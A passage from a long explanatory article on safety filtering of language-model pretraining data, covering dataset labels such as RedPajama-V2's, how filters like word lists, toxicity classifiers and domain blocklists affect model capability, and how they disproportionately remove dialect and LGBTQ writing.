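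They did remove text that triggered a second warning, which is based on a list of pornographic keywords. Before deciding which warnings to act on, they read samples from several languages in each writing system and found that the warnings generally pointed to bad text or to a wrongly identified language. They deleted flagged text only when they trusted the label. Leaving a label unused can therefore be a considered decision, but a user who trains on the whole dataset still gets the adult pages.

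Most of the keywords are Chinese, and some came from the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fixed set of tokens the model uses to represent text. Kargaran and colleagues found many pornographic and gambling terms there, checked the longer Chinese entries by hand and added the offending ones to their list. Strings that are frequent in the text used to build a vocabulary get a token of their own, so this suggests that Chinese spam was common in the text OpenAI used to build GPT-4o's. The finding doesn't show whether OpenAI removed that spam before training the model.

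Chinese keywords are of little use for filtering text in most of the dataset's other languages. Kargaran and colleagues say they lacked tools for removing adult content, especially in languages that don't mark the boundaries between words. They didn't train a model on the data, so they can't say what difference their filtering made.

### ROOTS and the BLOOM model

ROOTS is the 1.6-terabyte dataset used to train BLOOM, a large multilingual model that more than a thousand volunteers developed in the BigScience project. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues report in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) that 62% of the text came from sources that participants had selected and documented. The other 38% came from OSCAR 21.09, which was based on a web snapshot from February 2021. OSCAR had no label for adult content then, so the BigScience team had to make its own.

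BLOOM's developers had two reasons for including web text despite its problems. Without it, they would have lacked about a third of the text they needed to make good use of their computing budget. They also wanted the model to be comparable with earlier ones, which had relied heavily on Common Crawl.

To filter out pornography, they removed pages with too high a share of flagged words. Using a share, rather than a count like eBay's, avoids penalising long pages. Contributors wrote a separate word list for each language, and native speakers then set the thresholds with a tool that showed what each filter would remove. The team asked the contributors to target pornographic spam and leave out general terms about sexuality. It also asked them to avoid false positives even if some spam got through, though Maini and colleagues later made the opposite choice.

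This took much more human work than applying a blocklist, and the team used OSCAR text only in the 13 languages for which they could find native speakers to set the thresholds. Together, the filters removed 17% of the English pages, 5% of the Basque ones and 49% of the Bengali ones. Pornographic spam accounts for only part of these figures, because the filters also targeted repetition and gibberish. Even after filtering, the English web pages contained more flagged words than the sources that participants had picked by hand.

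### Datasets that arrive already filtered

C4 is an older English web dataset that Google researchers created to train their T5 models. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reports that it is available both filtered and unfiltered. Its filter uses the same list of obscene terms that RedPajama-V2 counts. According to the paper, the filter flagged any text with even one listed word, whereas eBay allowed up to four.

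C4 is a useful case because developers can choose either version without processing the data themselves. The team behind RedPajama-V1 used C4's standard English version. Their C4 portion has 175 billion tokens, the size that Weber and colleagues give for the filtered dataset. But the largest part of RedPajama-V1, with 878 billion tokens, comes directly from Common Crawl. The team filtered that part for quality and describes no safety filter for it.

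The same training collection contains web text that had passed a bad-word filter and five times as much that apparently had not. This fits the team's goal of reproducing LLaMA's data. Meta's published description included C4 but no separate safety step for the Common Crawl text, so adding one would have made the copy less faithful. BigScience also wanted to keep its model comparable with others, but it filtered its web text anyway.

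Dolma's developers also filtered the dataset before publishing it, so anyone who trained on it, as the Allen Institute did with its first OLMo model, used the filter by default. Stranisci and Hardmeier call Dolma an exception to the secrecy they found elsewhere. Its developers published their filtering code and tested their toxicity classifier on different dialects of English.

### How much harmful text is in web data?

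How much text a safety filter removes depends heavily on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They found the people named in the text and applied seven filters to the passages that mentioned them. Perspective, Google's online toxicity classifier, removed about 0.1% of these mentions at a threshold of 0.8, while the word list from C4 removed about 2.6%.

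The filters also flagged different sentences as harmful. The classifier profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences flagged by a fastText classifier trained on the same public comments as Dolma's. Among the word lists, the most common matches for C4's were sexual words such as "porn" and "nude", while those for HateBase, a list of hateful terms, included "slave" and "blacks". A single percentage for the harmful share of a dataset therefore means little without the name of the tool that produced it.

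Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether filtering for quality also removes harmful text, as some developers may hope. They trained one classifier to recognise text resembling Wikipedia and another to recognise text resembling OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended. They then counted how many of the sentences flagged by the other filters passed these two.

| Quality filter | All sentences kept | Harmful sentences kept |
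|---|---|---|
| Resembles Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% |
| Resembles OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% |

Both filters were worse at removing harmful sentences than random deletion would have been. Deleting 45% of the sentences at random would leave about 55% of the harmful ones, but the OpenWebText filter left 69%. The harmful share of the remaining text would therefore rise by about a quarter. (For the Wikipedia filter, the paper also gives 93.5% in one place, which would make the result slightly worse.)

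The experiment covers only passages that name people, and its count of harmful sentences includes errors made by the word lists and classifiers. Still, it does not support the idea that a quality filter can replace a safety filter. The Common Crawl portion of RedPajama-V1 had only a quality filter, trained to recognise the kind of page that Wikipedia cites.

### How many developers report filtering?

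Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and datasets, most of which they found through public rankings of models. They searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "hate", then sorted the methods into eight categories. Some developers appear in more than one category.

| Category | What the developer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Trains only on trusted collections such as Wikipedia | BERT, RoBERTa |
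| Document seeding | Picks web pages by a rule, such as votes on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Removes pages unlike a trusted collection | Gopher, GLaM |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes text that a classifier scores as harmful | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Yi-Lightning |
| Rule-based | Removes text that contains listed words or breaks other rules | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
| URL blocklist | Removes pages from listed sites | Falcon |
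| Human in the loop | Has people choose sources or rate text | LaMDA, BLOOM, Phi-3.5 |
| Safety policy | Follows the team's own policy | Gemini, EXAONE 3.5 |
| Not mentioned | Reports no such filtering | GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and six others |

The survey's table has 37 entries because it usually lists only the latest model in a family. Ten have no mention of filtering, and only six appear in the three categories that directly remove harmful text (toxicity classifiers, rules and URL blocklists). The table's first three categories were mostly ways of getting well-written text, and the experiment with quality filters gives little reason to count them as protection.

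More than six developers actually filtered. BLOOM's developers removed pornographic spam with word lists, but the survey lists them only under human involvement. Gemini's developers say they removed harmful content in line with their policies. eBay, which isn't in the survey, used both of RedPajama-V2's safety labels.

At least one entry may err in the other direction. According to the survey, the Pile's developers used profanity-check to remove toxic text. Laurençon and colleagues instead describe the Pile as a model of good documentation whose developers analysed how much pejorative content it contained. The second description is probably right, and the survey seems to list a measurement as a filter. If so, developers who trained on the Pile received the data with the profane sentences still in it.

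Stranisci and Hardmeier see a trend in the reports. Developers of early models such as BERT paid little attention to harmful text. After a widely read critique of large language models in 2021, some teams filtered their data and published their methods. More recent developers have said less about filtering and relied more on post-training, as Meta did when it left toxic text in Llama 2's data. There is fairly good evidence that developers now report less about filtering, but weaker evidence that they filter less, because there are other explanations for why several of the ten reports don't mention it.

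Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are existing models that researchers trained further to follow instructions, so their developers had no pretraining data to filter. Other developers, such as OpenAI with GPT-4, disclosed almost nothing about their training data, so the lack of any mention of a safety filter is little evidence that they didn't use one. A developer that trains on an already filtered dataset, such as C4, may also see no reason to describe what someone else removed.

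Even a fairly open report can make it hard to find out what happened to the safety labels. In the section on training data, Herold and colleagues mention only "quality signals" and matching RefinedWeb. The count of obscene terms and the domain blocklist appear in the appendix, in the last two rows of a long table.

Google's report on Gemma is as brief about filtering as the Beam report. It says the company used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text, but it doesn't give the thresholds or the amount removed.

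The survey's newest models date from late 2024, so it can't show whether the decline continued. Since then, O'Brien et al., Maini et al., and Chen et al. have all filtered pretraining data for safety, but none relied on labels that came with a public dataset.

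## What capability does a model lose when labelled data is removed?

A developer may leave safety labels unused for fear that filtering will make the model less capable. Filtering could do this in three ways.

Most simply, removing labelled data leaves a model with less text to learn from. Even a hateful page contains ordinary sentences from which a model learns grammar and facts. A filter may also remove harmless subjects that often appear beside harmful ones. Stability AI's strict filter for sexual content probably left Stable Diffusion 2.0 with too few pictures of people for this reason. A filter for abusive language can also remove novels and histories of racism.

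Finally, the model may lose knowledge of the harmful material itself. A developer wants this when the material explains how to make a nerve agent, but it is a drawback when a social network wants to use the model to recognise hate speech.

A developer can collect more text to make up for what is missing, and a more accurate filter will keep more text on harmless subjects, but neither helps a model recognise material that the developer deliberately withheld.

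### Why the amount of training text must match

Suppose model A trains on 100 billion tokens. A filter removes 10 billion of them, and model B trains once on the remaining 90 billion. If B scores two points lower on a test, the cause may be the kind of text removed or just the smaller amount of text.

A third model, C, can separate the two explanations. It trains on the original data minus 10 billion tokens chosen at random. If S stands for a model's score, then

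S(A) − S(B) = [S(A) − S(C)] + [S(C) − S(B)]

The first bracket is the drop in score from having less text, and the second is the drop from losing this particular text. If C also scores two points below A, the filter lowered the score no more than random deletion did.

Researchers can instead give B as much text as A. If they repeat some of the filtered data, B processes as many tokens as A but still sees fewer unique ones. If they draw replacements from a larger pool, B also sees as much unique text as A. This is the fairest test of what the filter removed, but it leaves out the effect of having less unique text, which a developer with no spare text would also face.

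Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) compared removing toxic text with random removal in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They trained small models on 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. A classifier marked about 3% of the sentences as toxic. Removing these slightly lowered the models' performance, but removing the same number of non-toxic sentences lowered it equally, so the whole loss came from having less text. Their models had so little text that losing any of it mattered, but a developer with trillions of tokens can usually replace what a filter removes.

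### Longpre and colleagues' experiments

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) report a widely cited test of toxicity filters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), changing the age, sources or filtering of the training text each time.

For the toxicity experiments, they used Google's Perspective to score every document in a version of C4 without its usual bad-word filter. They removed documents that scored above a threshold, and tried five different thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06. For comparison, they trained other models on text selected by a quality filter, which kept documents resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

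The researchers tested three abilities. To measure question answering, they trained each model further on one public set of questions and tested it on more than two dozen others. To measure toxicity recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of hate speech and had it classify new ones. To measure toxic text generation, they had each model continue thousands of opening passages, then scored the results for toxicity with Perspective.

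The table shows the percentage change from a model trained on unfiltered C4. A negative number in the last column means less toxic output.

| Filter | Text kept | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Generating toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse toxicity, below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Toxicity, above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Toxicity, above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
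| Toxicity, above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Toxicity, above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Toxicity, above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Quality, lenient | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Quality, strict | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |

Stricter toxicity filters reduced toxic output much more than they reduced question-answering performance. At the 0.7 threshold, toxic output fell by 24% and question-answering performance by 1.2%. At 0.3, the chance of at least one toxic result among 25 continuations of a harmless passage fell from 42% to 20%. These figures may somewhat overstate the filters' benefit, because Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the output. Abuse that Perspective can't detect would have stayed in the training text and not been counted in the results.

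The strictest filter clearly reduced the models' ability to recognise hate speech. Most of that loss was on DynaHate, a collection whose examples are designed to fool classifiers. On its hardest set, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On another collection, Toxigen, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Training on labelled examples afterwards did not fully replace what the models would have learned from toxic web pages.

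By contrast, the inverse filter improved the model at both question answering and recognising toxicity, even though it removed 8% of the text. The model also produced 16% more toxic text, but this matters less in a tool that only classifies comments. Longpre and colleagues recommend such filters for building models that detect abuse.

The quality filters improved question answering even when they removed more than half of the text, but also made the models more toxic. This fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that such filters keep harmful sentences more often than others.

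### Did the filtered models simply have too little text?

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the lower question-answering scores may be due to the smaller amount of training data. They list one set of training settings for all the 1.5-billion-parameter models: 88,064 steps, each on 4,096 passages of 512 tokens. Each model therefore appears to have processed the same number of tokens, about 185 billion.

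The models did not train on the same amount of distinct text. If the unfiltered collection held 200 billion tokens (a figure invented for illustration), the unfiltered model would have stopped training before finishing one pass. The model with the strictest filter would have had only 122 billion tokens and trained on about half of them twice.

Training on some text twice probably did little harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier research that found the benefit of repeating data starts to diminish after about four passes.

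Other results from Longpre and colleagues suggest that the kind of text mattered more than the amount. The strict quality filter removed more text than any of the toxicity filters, yet question answering still improved. When they removed whole sources from the Pile, leaving out code and mathematics (19% of the text) lowered question answering by 0.1%, while leaving out books (7%) lowered it by 2.7%. Still, without a model trained on randomly reduced text, nobody can say exactly how much of the loss came from having less text.

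A likelier explanation is that toxicity filters remove a lot of good prose. The C4 documents that Perspective rated highly toxic were 2.5 times as long as average and scored higher for quality than the least toxic ones. Books stood out among the Pile's sources for both profanity and quality. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) also argues that removing toxic text makes the remaining data less varied.

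Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once because of the expense, so small differences may be due to chance. The paper gives two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, and they differ by as much as 1.9 points on one test of hate speech recognition. The steady decline as the filter gets stricter is harder to explain by chance.

### Earlier tests and a result in the other direction

Two years earlier, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) had found a small loss from removing much less text, in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*. The team, at the AI company Cohere, started with 366 gigabytes of web text and a language model trained on all of it. They wrote short "trigger phrases" expressing racist or nationalist views and appended each one to the opening of every document. They then used the model to calculate log p(t|d), the log-probability that phrase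 t follows document d, which is higher for a racist slogan after a racist essay than after a recipe.

After a blocklist had removed pages with slurs and explicit terms, they removed any remaining document whose highest score for any phrase was above −4.0. The final dataset was 3.7% smaller than the original. Models trained on it produced less toxic text but did slightly worse on two standard tests than models trained on the unfiltered data. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage from a novel, and lm1b measures how well a model predicts sentences from the news.

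Ngo and colleagues wondered whether the tests rewarded offensive language, since 2.3% of the lm1b examples contained a word from the blocklist. They compared two smaller models, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered only with the blocklist. They evaluated both on the full tests and again without the examples that contained blocklisted words.

| Training text | LAMBADA, all examples | LAMBADA, cleaned | lm1b perplexity, all examples | lm1b perplexity, cleaned |
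|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 48.97% | 48.89% | 73.12 | 85.69 |
| Blocklist-filtered | 46.15% | 46.17% | 80.44 | 94.31 |

Removing offensive questions from the tests barely changed the gap, so those questions don't explain the loss. The filtered model still trailed by almost three points on LAMBADA, and its perplexity on lm1b (where lower is better) was still 10% higher.

The blocklist may be a better explanation, because it removes any page with a listed word, whatever the context. Models trained on text that passed both filters did better than models trained on text that passed only the blocklist. The second filter left less text to train on, so a shortage of text can't explain the difference.

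*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also reports that a 1.4-billion-parameter model's score on LAMBADA fell from 50.1% to 48.5% with a toxicity threshold of 0.2, and to 43.9% with a threshold of 0.1. These thresholds are stricter than any that Longpre and colleagues tried, and they would remove a lot of fiction with strong language or violent scenes. Because LAMBADA is built from novels, it is likely to overstate how much such a filter reduces a model's general capability.

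*Dolma* reports the opposite result. It compares test models of 1.2 billion parameters trained with and without its filters for hate and sexual content, on up to 150 billion tokens each. The filtered models did better on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible ending for a short description.

Dolma had more than two trillion tokens of web text, so the test models still had enough data after filtering. Removing sentences instead of whole pages also limited the loss of good text. Much of what the filters removed may have been pornographic spam, which teaches a model little. A toxicity filter can therefore improve a model if the developer has plenty of text and the filter removes mostly junk.

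### Removing knowledge of weapons

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested their narrower filter, which removes text about weapons of mass destruction, by training pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. Both datasets had the same number of examples, so any difference between the models in a pair should come from the kind of text removed.

They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that a model can answer correctly 25% of the time by guessing. Filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the accuracy above guessing:

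(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filtered model showed no significant drop on any of the general tests, which covered prose, code, mathematics and MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on many subjects. The team also looked separately at MMLU's chemistry and biology questions because those subjects are closest to the removed material. Those scores fell most when the filter was too strict. Mathematics scores rose at some filter thresholds and fell at others, which suggests noise.

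This is better evidence than the toxicity experiments about what happens when a model loses a subject, because the filtered and unfiltered models were trained on the same amount of data. However, the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so it had little dangerous knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues also picked the threshold after seeing how several performed on the same tests, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is.

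The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score on the team's artificial test documents, but adding it as a second filtering step slightly increased the trained model's score on the weapons questions, which filtering was meant to lower. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real web pages. The only sure way to learn how a filter affects a model's capabilities is to train a model on the filtered data.

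O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering left the other abilities of their 6.9-billion-parameter model largely intact. However, general exam questions can't measure everything that honest users lose. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. A model could therefore keep its MMLU score and still be less useful to a virologist.

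### Removing words instead of documents

Removing less of each document can protect a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. An article about growing vegetables in water might mention *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. A document filter must keep or delete the whole article, while a token filter can remove a few words and keep the rest.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford compared the two approaches. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. These models were too small to show much dangerous knowledge, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

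They filtered tokens in two ways. In the milder version, medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. The stricter version also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the originals never appeared in the input.

They measured the damage by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. To match the largest model trained with document filtering, it would need about one thirtieth of the computation that model used, and less than one seven-thousandth if the model was trained with the stricter token filtering.

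The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered models' written answers to health questions were about ten times less likely to be correct. Token filtering also slightly reduced biology scores, but the filtered models' scores in other subjects didn't noticeably change.

Rathi and Radford also varied how much text they removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. Removing more tokens still made the models worse at everything, so more precise filtering reduces the unintended loss of ability but doesn't eliminate it.

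### Why toxicity filters and weapons filters give different answers

In the experiments by Roland and colleagues, text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language together made up only 1% of the main training data. That much text is easy to replace, and losing it does little harm even if it isn't replaced. Toxicity filters often remove much more text. The thresholds that Longpre and colleagues tested removed up to 39% of C4.

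Insults are also spread across more subjects than instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, most of which are in technical documents on a few subjects. People insult each other in novels, court transcripts, political arguments and football forums. A filter for insults therefore removes text on almost every subject, and the model learns a little less about each.

The goal of filtering also depends on what is removed. A weapons filter works if the model no longer understands the removed material. A developer who filters toxic text usually wants a model that won't write abuse but can still recognise it. Longpre and colleagues treat the drop in recognition as a drawback, but a similar drop would be a success in a weapons experiment.

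Rathi and Radford suggest another reason. A model that has never seen medical terms can easily classify a medical question as unfamiliar. But hate speech mostly uses words that also appear elsewhere in the training data, so recognising it requires learning how people use those words to demean others.

One of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained simple classifiers on the filtered models' internal activity. These classifiers distinguished medical from non-medical text almost as well as classifiers trained on an unfiltered model, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, which requires some knowledge of medicine.

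A model can learn about an omitted topic from material that overlaps with it. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and left out some topics. On one of these, stories about deadlines, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65% of its training, evidently because other stories had taught it much of what it needed. Toxic language overlaps with ordinary language in a similar way, so removing toxic documents reduces abuse but doesn't eliminate it.

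The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower kinds of behaviour. The favourable results for weapons filters are therefore poor evidence that a toxicity filter will leave a model's capabilities intact, and Longpre and colleagues' results give little reason to avoid filtering out weapons knowledge.

### Do the results hold for larger models?

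The most capable models are far larger than those in these experiments. Researchers can't usually afford to train a model that large twice, so they train a series of smaller ones and look for a trend.

In three such series, filtering became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine. Roland and colleagues compared models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. As size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened for the removed subjects but stayed small for everything else.

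*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models that learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of ordinary language. These models can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data to make the models less useful for designing dangerous viruses. Every model was trained on about 315 billion tokens, regardless of its size or filter.

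They then compared predictions with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that reaches 1 when the model ranks all the mutations correctly.

| Improvement from 8 million to 3 billion parameters | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other proteins | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The filtered models gained only 36% as much on viral proteins as the unfiltered ones, but almost exactly as much on other proteins. The gap grows with model size because filtered models improve on the removed subject much more slowly than unfiltered models do.

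The loss varied widely between viruses. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The largest filtered model lost almost nothing on the family that includes influenza. A developer who looked only at the average loss might think the filter had made the model less useful for work on influenza.

The trend could reverse in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from documents it finds with a search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats it as an open question whether models that learn more from each example will need more extensive filtering.

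Having less text may also become more harmful. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five common filters for language and quality, which left between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did better on the filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample after enough passes through the data. The larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

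Mohri and colleagues estimate from a series of such experiments that a model trained on 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl might start to beat one trained on filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a trillion-parameter model once on all that text would require about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, about 700 times fewer.

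They didn't test safety filters, and a filter that removes 3% of a dataset leaves much more text for training than one that removes half. They measured how well models predict text, which doesn't show whether a model will produce abuse. But their results show that a filter that helps a small model can make a larger one worse, so Dolma's gain at 1.2 billion parameters might not hold for larger models.

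The largest model in the toxicity experiments has 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the experiments tests how the loss of capability changes with model size. AI companies may have better evidence from their own training runs. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the documents released with models often omit how much data the developer filtered, which makes it hard for anyone else to compare the results.

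## How often are the labels wrong, and whose writing and pictures do they remove?

Some developers don't use safety labels because they don't trust them. A filter that mislabels medical advice as pornography, or Black Americans' everyday English as abuse, removes text that the developer wanted to keep. The trained model may then work worse for some people than for others.

Researchers can measure how often labels are wrong by reading flagged items and counting the harmless ones. They can also compare how often a filter removes text by or about different groups. A gap between groups is a reason to check the removed pages by hand, but it doesn't prove that the filter made mistakes, because more of one group's pages may be pornographic. Researchers have mostly done these checks on small samples.

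### Word lists

Word lists ignore context. C4 removed any page that contained even one word from its list, which includes "sex", so it would remove a clinic's advice on safe sex along with pornography. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces the list to an attempt to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions. Blocking a harmless word does more damage in a dataset, because it removes a whole page rather than one suggestion.

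Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the list had removed and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. Many of the remaining pages clearly had little to do with pornography, though not all were harmless, since the list also contains slurs.

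Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. The team read 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list correctly removed most of the pages the team read, but it also removed much of the ordinary writing about gay people.

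The team also estimated each page's dialect, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places they came from. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. One reason may be that the list contains slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed and can use without giving offence.

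These figures are removal rates, and Dodge and colleagues don't report how many of the removed pages in each dialect were harmless. A model trained on tweets may also misclassify other informal writing, including some pornography, as African American English. The dialect accounts for only 0.07% of C4's pages, and restoring everything the word list removed would raise that to about 0.11%, so the list isn't the main reason C4 has so little of it.

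Word lists miss harmful text too, because people can demean others through innuendo without using a listed word. For *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade a million pages each from Common Crawl and C4. Harmful sexual pages made up 2.2% of the Common Crawl sample but only 0.5% of the C4 sample. Pages promoting hate or violence made up 0.2% of the Common Crawl sample and 0.3% of the C4 sample. C4's developers also applied other filters, so these figures don't isolate the word list's effect, but the list seems to have been far more effective against pornography than against hatred.

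### Classifiers that confuse dialect with abuse

A toxicity classifier scores whole sentences, but it learns from human ratings and can repeat the raters' mistakes. According to Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, raters who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic. They also explain that abusive comments often target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common among the toxic examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse.

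Xu and colleagues applied several toxicity-reduction methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, versions of the same tweets in African American English, and harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets mentioning minorities.

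With another method, the gap between dialects grew as Xu and colleagues made the treatment stronger. Before treatment, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Differences in subject can't explain this, because the tweets came in matched pairs. But the team treated a model that was already pretrained, so their figures don't show how much damage a pretraining filter would do.

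In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on C4 after removing pages that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages respectively. They measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia sentences about different people.

The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well. Filtering made the models worse at both, but more so for women. Among ethnic groups, the decline was greatest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Filtering also worsened predictions more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English.

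These thresholds were very strict. Perspective's score is meant to estimate the probability that a text is toxic, and about four fifths of the pages removed at the 0.05 threshold scored no more than 0.2, so by that estimate they were at least 80% likely to be harmless. Removing only pages that score above 0.8 would presumably cause a much smaller gap between groups, but the experiment didn't include that filter.

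Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate what the models wrote. For models with strong measures against toxicity, most passages that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the passages scoring above 0.5 from the most strictly filtered model.

The ratings also cast doubt on Perspective's treatment of dialect. The team had the unfiltered model continue tweets in African American English and White-aligned English, 25 times per tweet. Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of the African American English tweets and 59% of the White-aligned ones. Human raters, who judged 100 continuations for each dialect, found almost no difference in toxicity between the two.

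Human ratings are an imperfect standard, however. Agreement between the raters was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some apparent classifier errors are therefore disagreements about what counts as toxic, which a better classifier wouldn't remove.

### Why RefinedWeb's developers filtered by address

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, who developed RefinedWeb, the dataset that eBay tried to match, knew about both problems. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) cites the removal of medical and legal pages from C4 and DeepMind's findings about minorities. The developers decided to filter adult content by web address alone, without examining the text.

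The filter blocked 4.6 million listed domains and also searched each address for suspicious words. A single explicit word such as "porn" was enough to remove a page, but milder words such as "sex" or "webcam" counted only if at least two appeared. The two-word rule was meant to spare medical and legal pages. The filter did not match short strings such as "ass", which occurs in "Massachusetts".

Lists of domains contain errors too. RefinedWeb's list came from UT1, the blocklist behind OSCAR's adult label. Abadji and colleagues checked 100 flagged French pages and found 23 false positives, two of them from LGBTQI+ sites. Most of the others were on sites that didn't belong on the list, perhaps because their addresses had once hosted pornography. The team also found that 1,063 flagged pages, 3.2% of all those in French, came from tetu.com, a site with LGBTQI+ content.

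RefinedWeb's developers corrected some of these errors by hand. The list matched 6.04 million of the 832 million pages they ran it on, or 0.73%. They then inspected every site with more than 4,000 matches. There can have been at most about 1,500 such sites, few enough to check by hand, and they included harmless blogging platforms and pop culture news sites. Fewer than 100 sites were wrongly listed, but they accounted for a significant part of what the list would have removed.

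Filtering by address can't remove a racist post from an ordinary discussion forum, though, unless the developer blocks the whole forum. The part of the list that Penedo and colleagues used has 4.5 million entries for adult sites and only 390 for sites promoting aggression, including hate and racism. They avoided many false positives but left most hateful text in place.

### Seven filters compared by gender and origin

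In their tests on Common Crawl, Stranisci and Hardmeier also measured whose names the filters removed. They matched names in the pages to Wikidata, a public database, and sorted the people by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

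| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality, resembles Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
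| Quality, resembles OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

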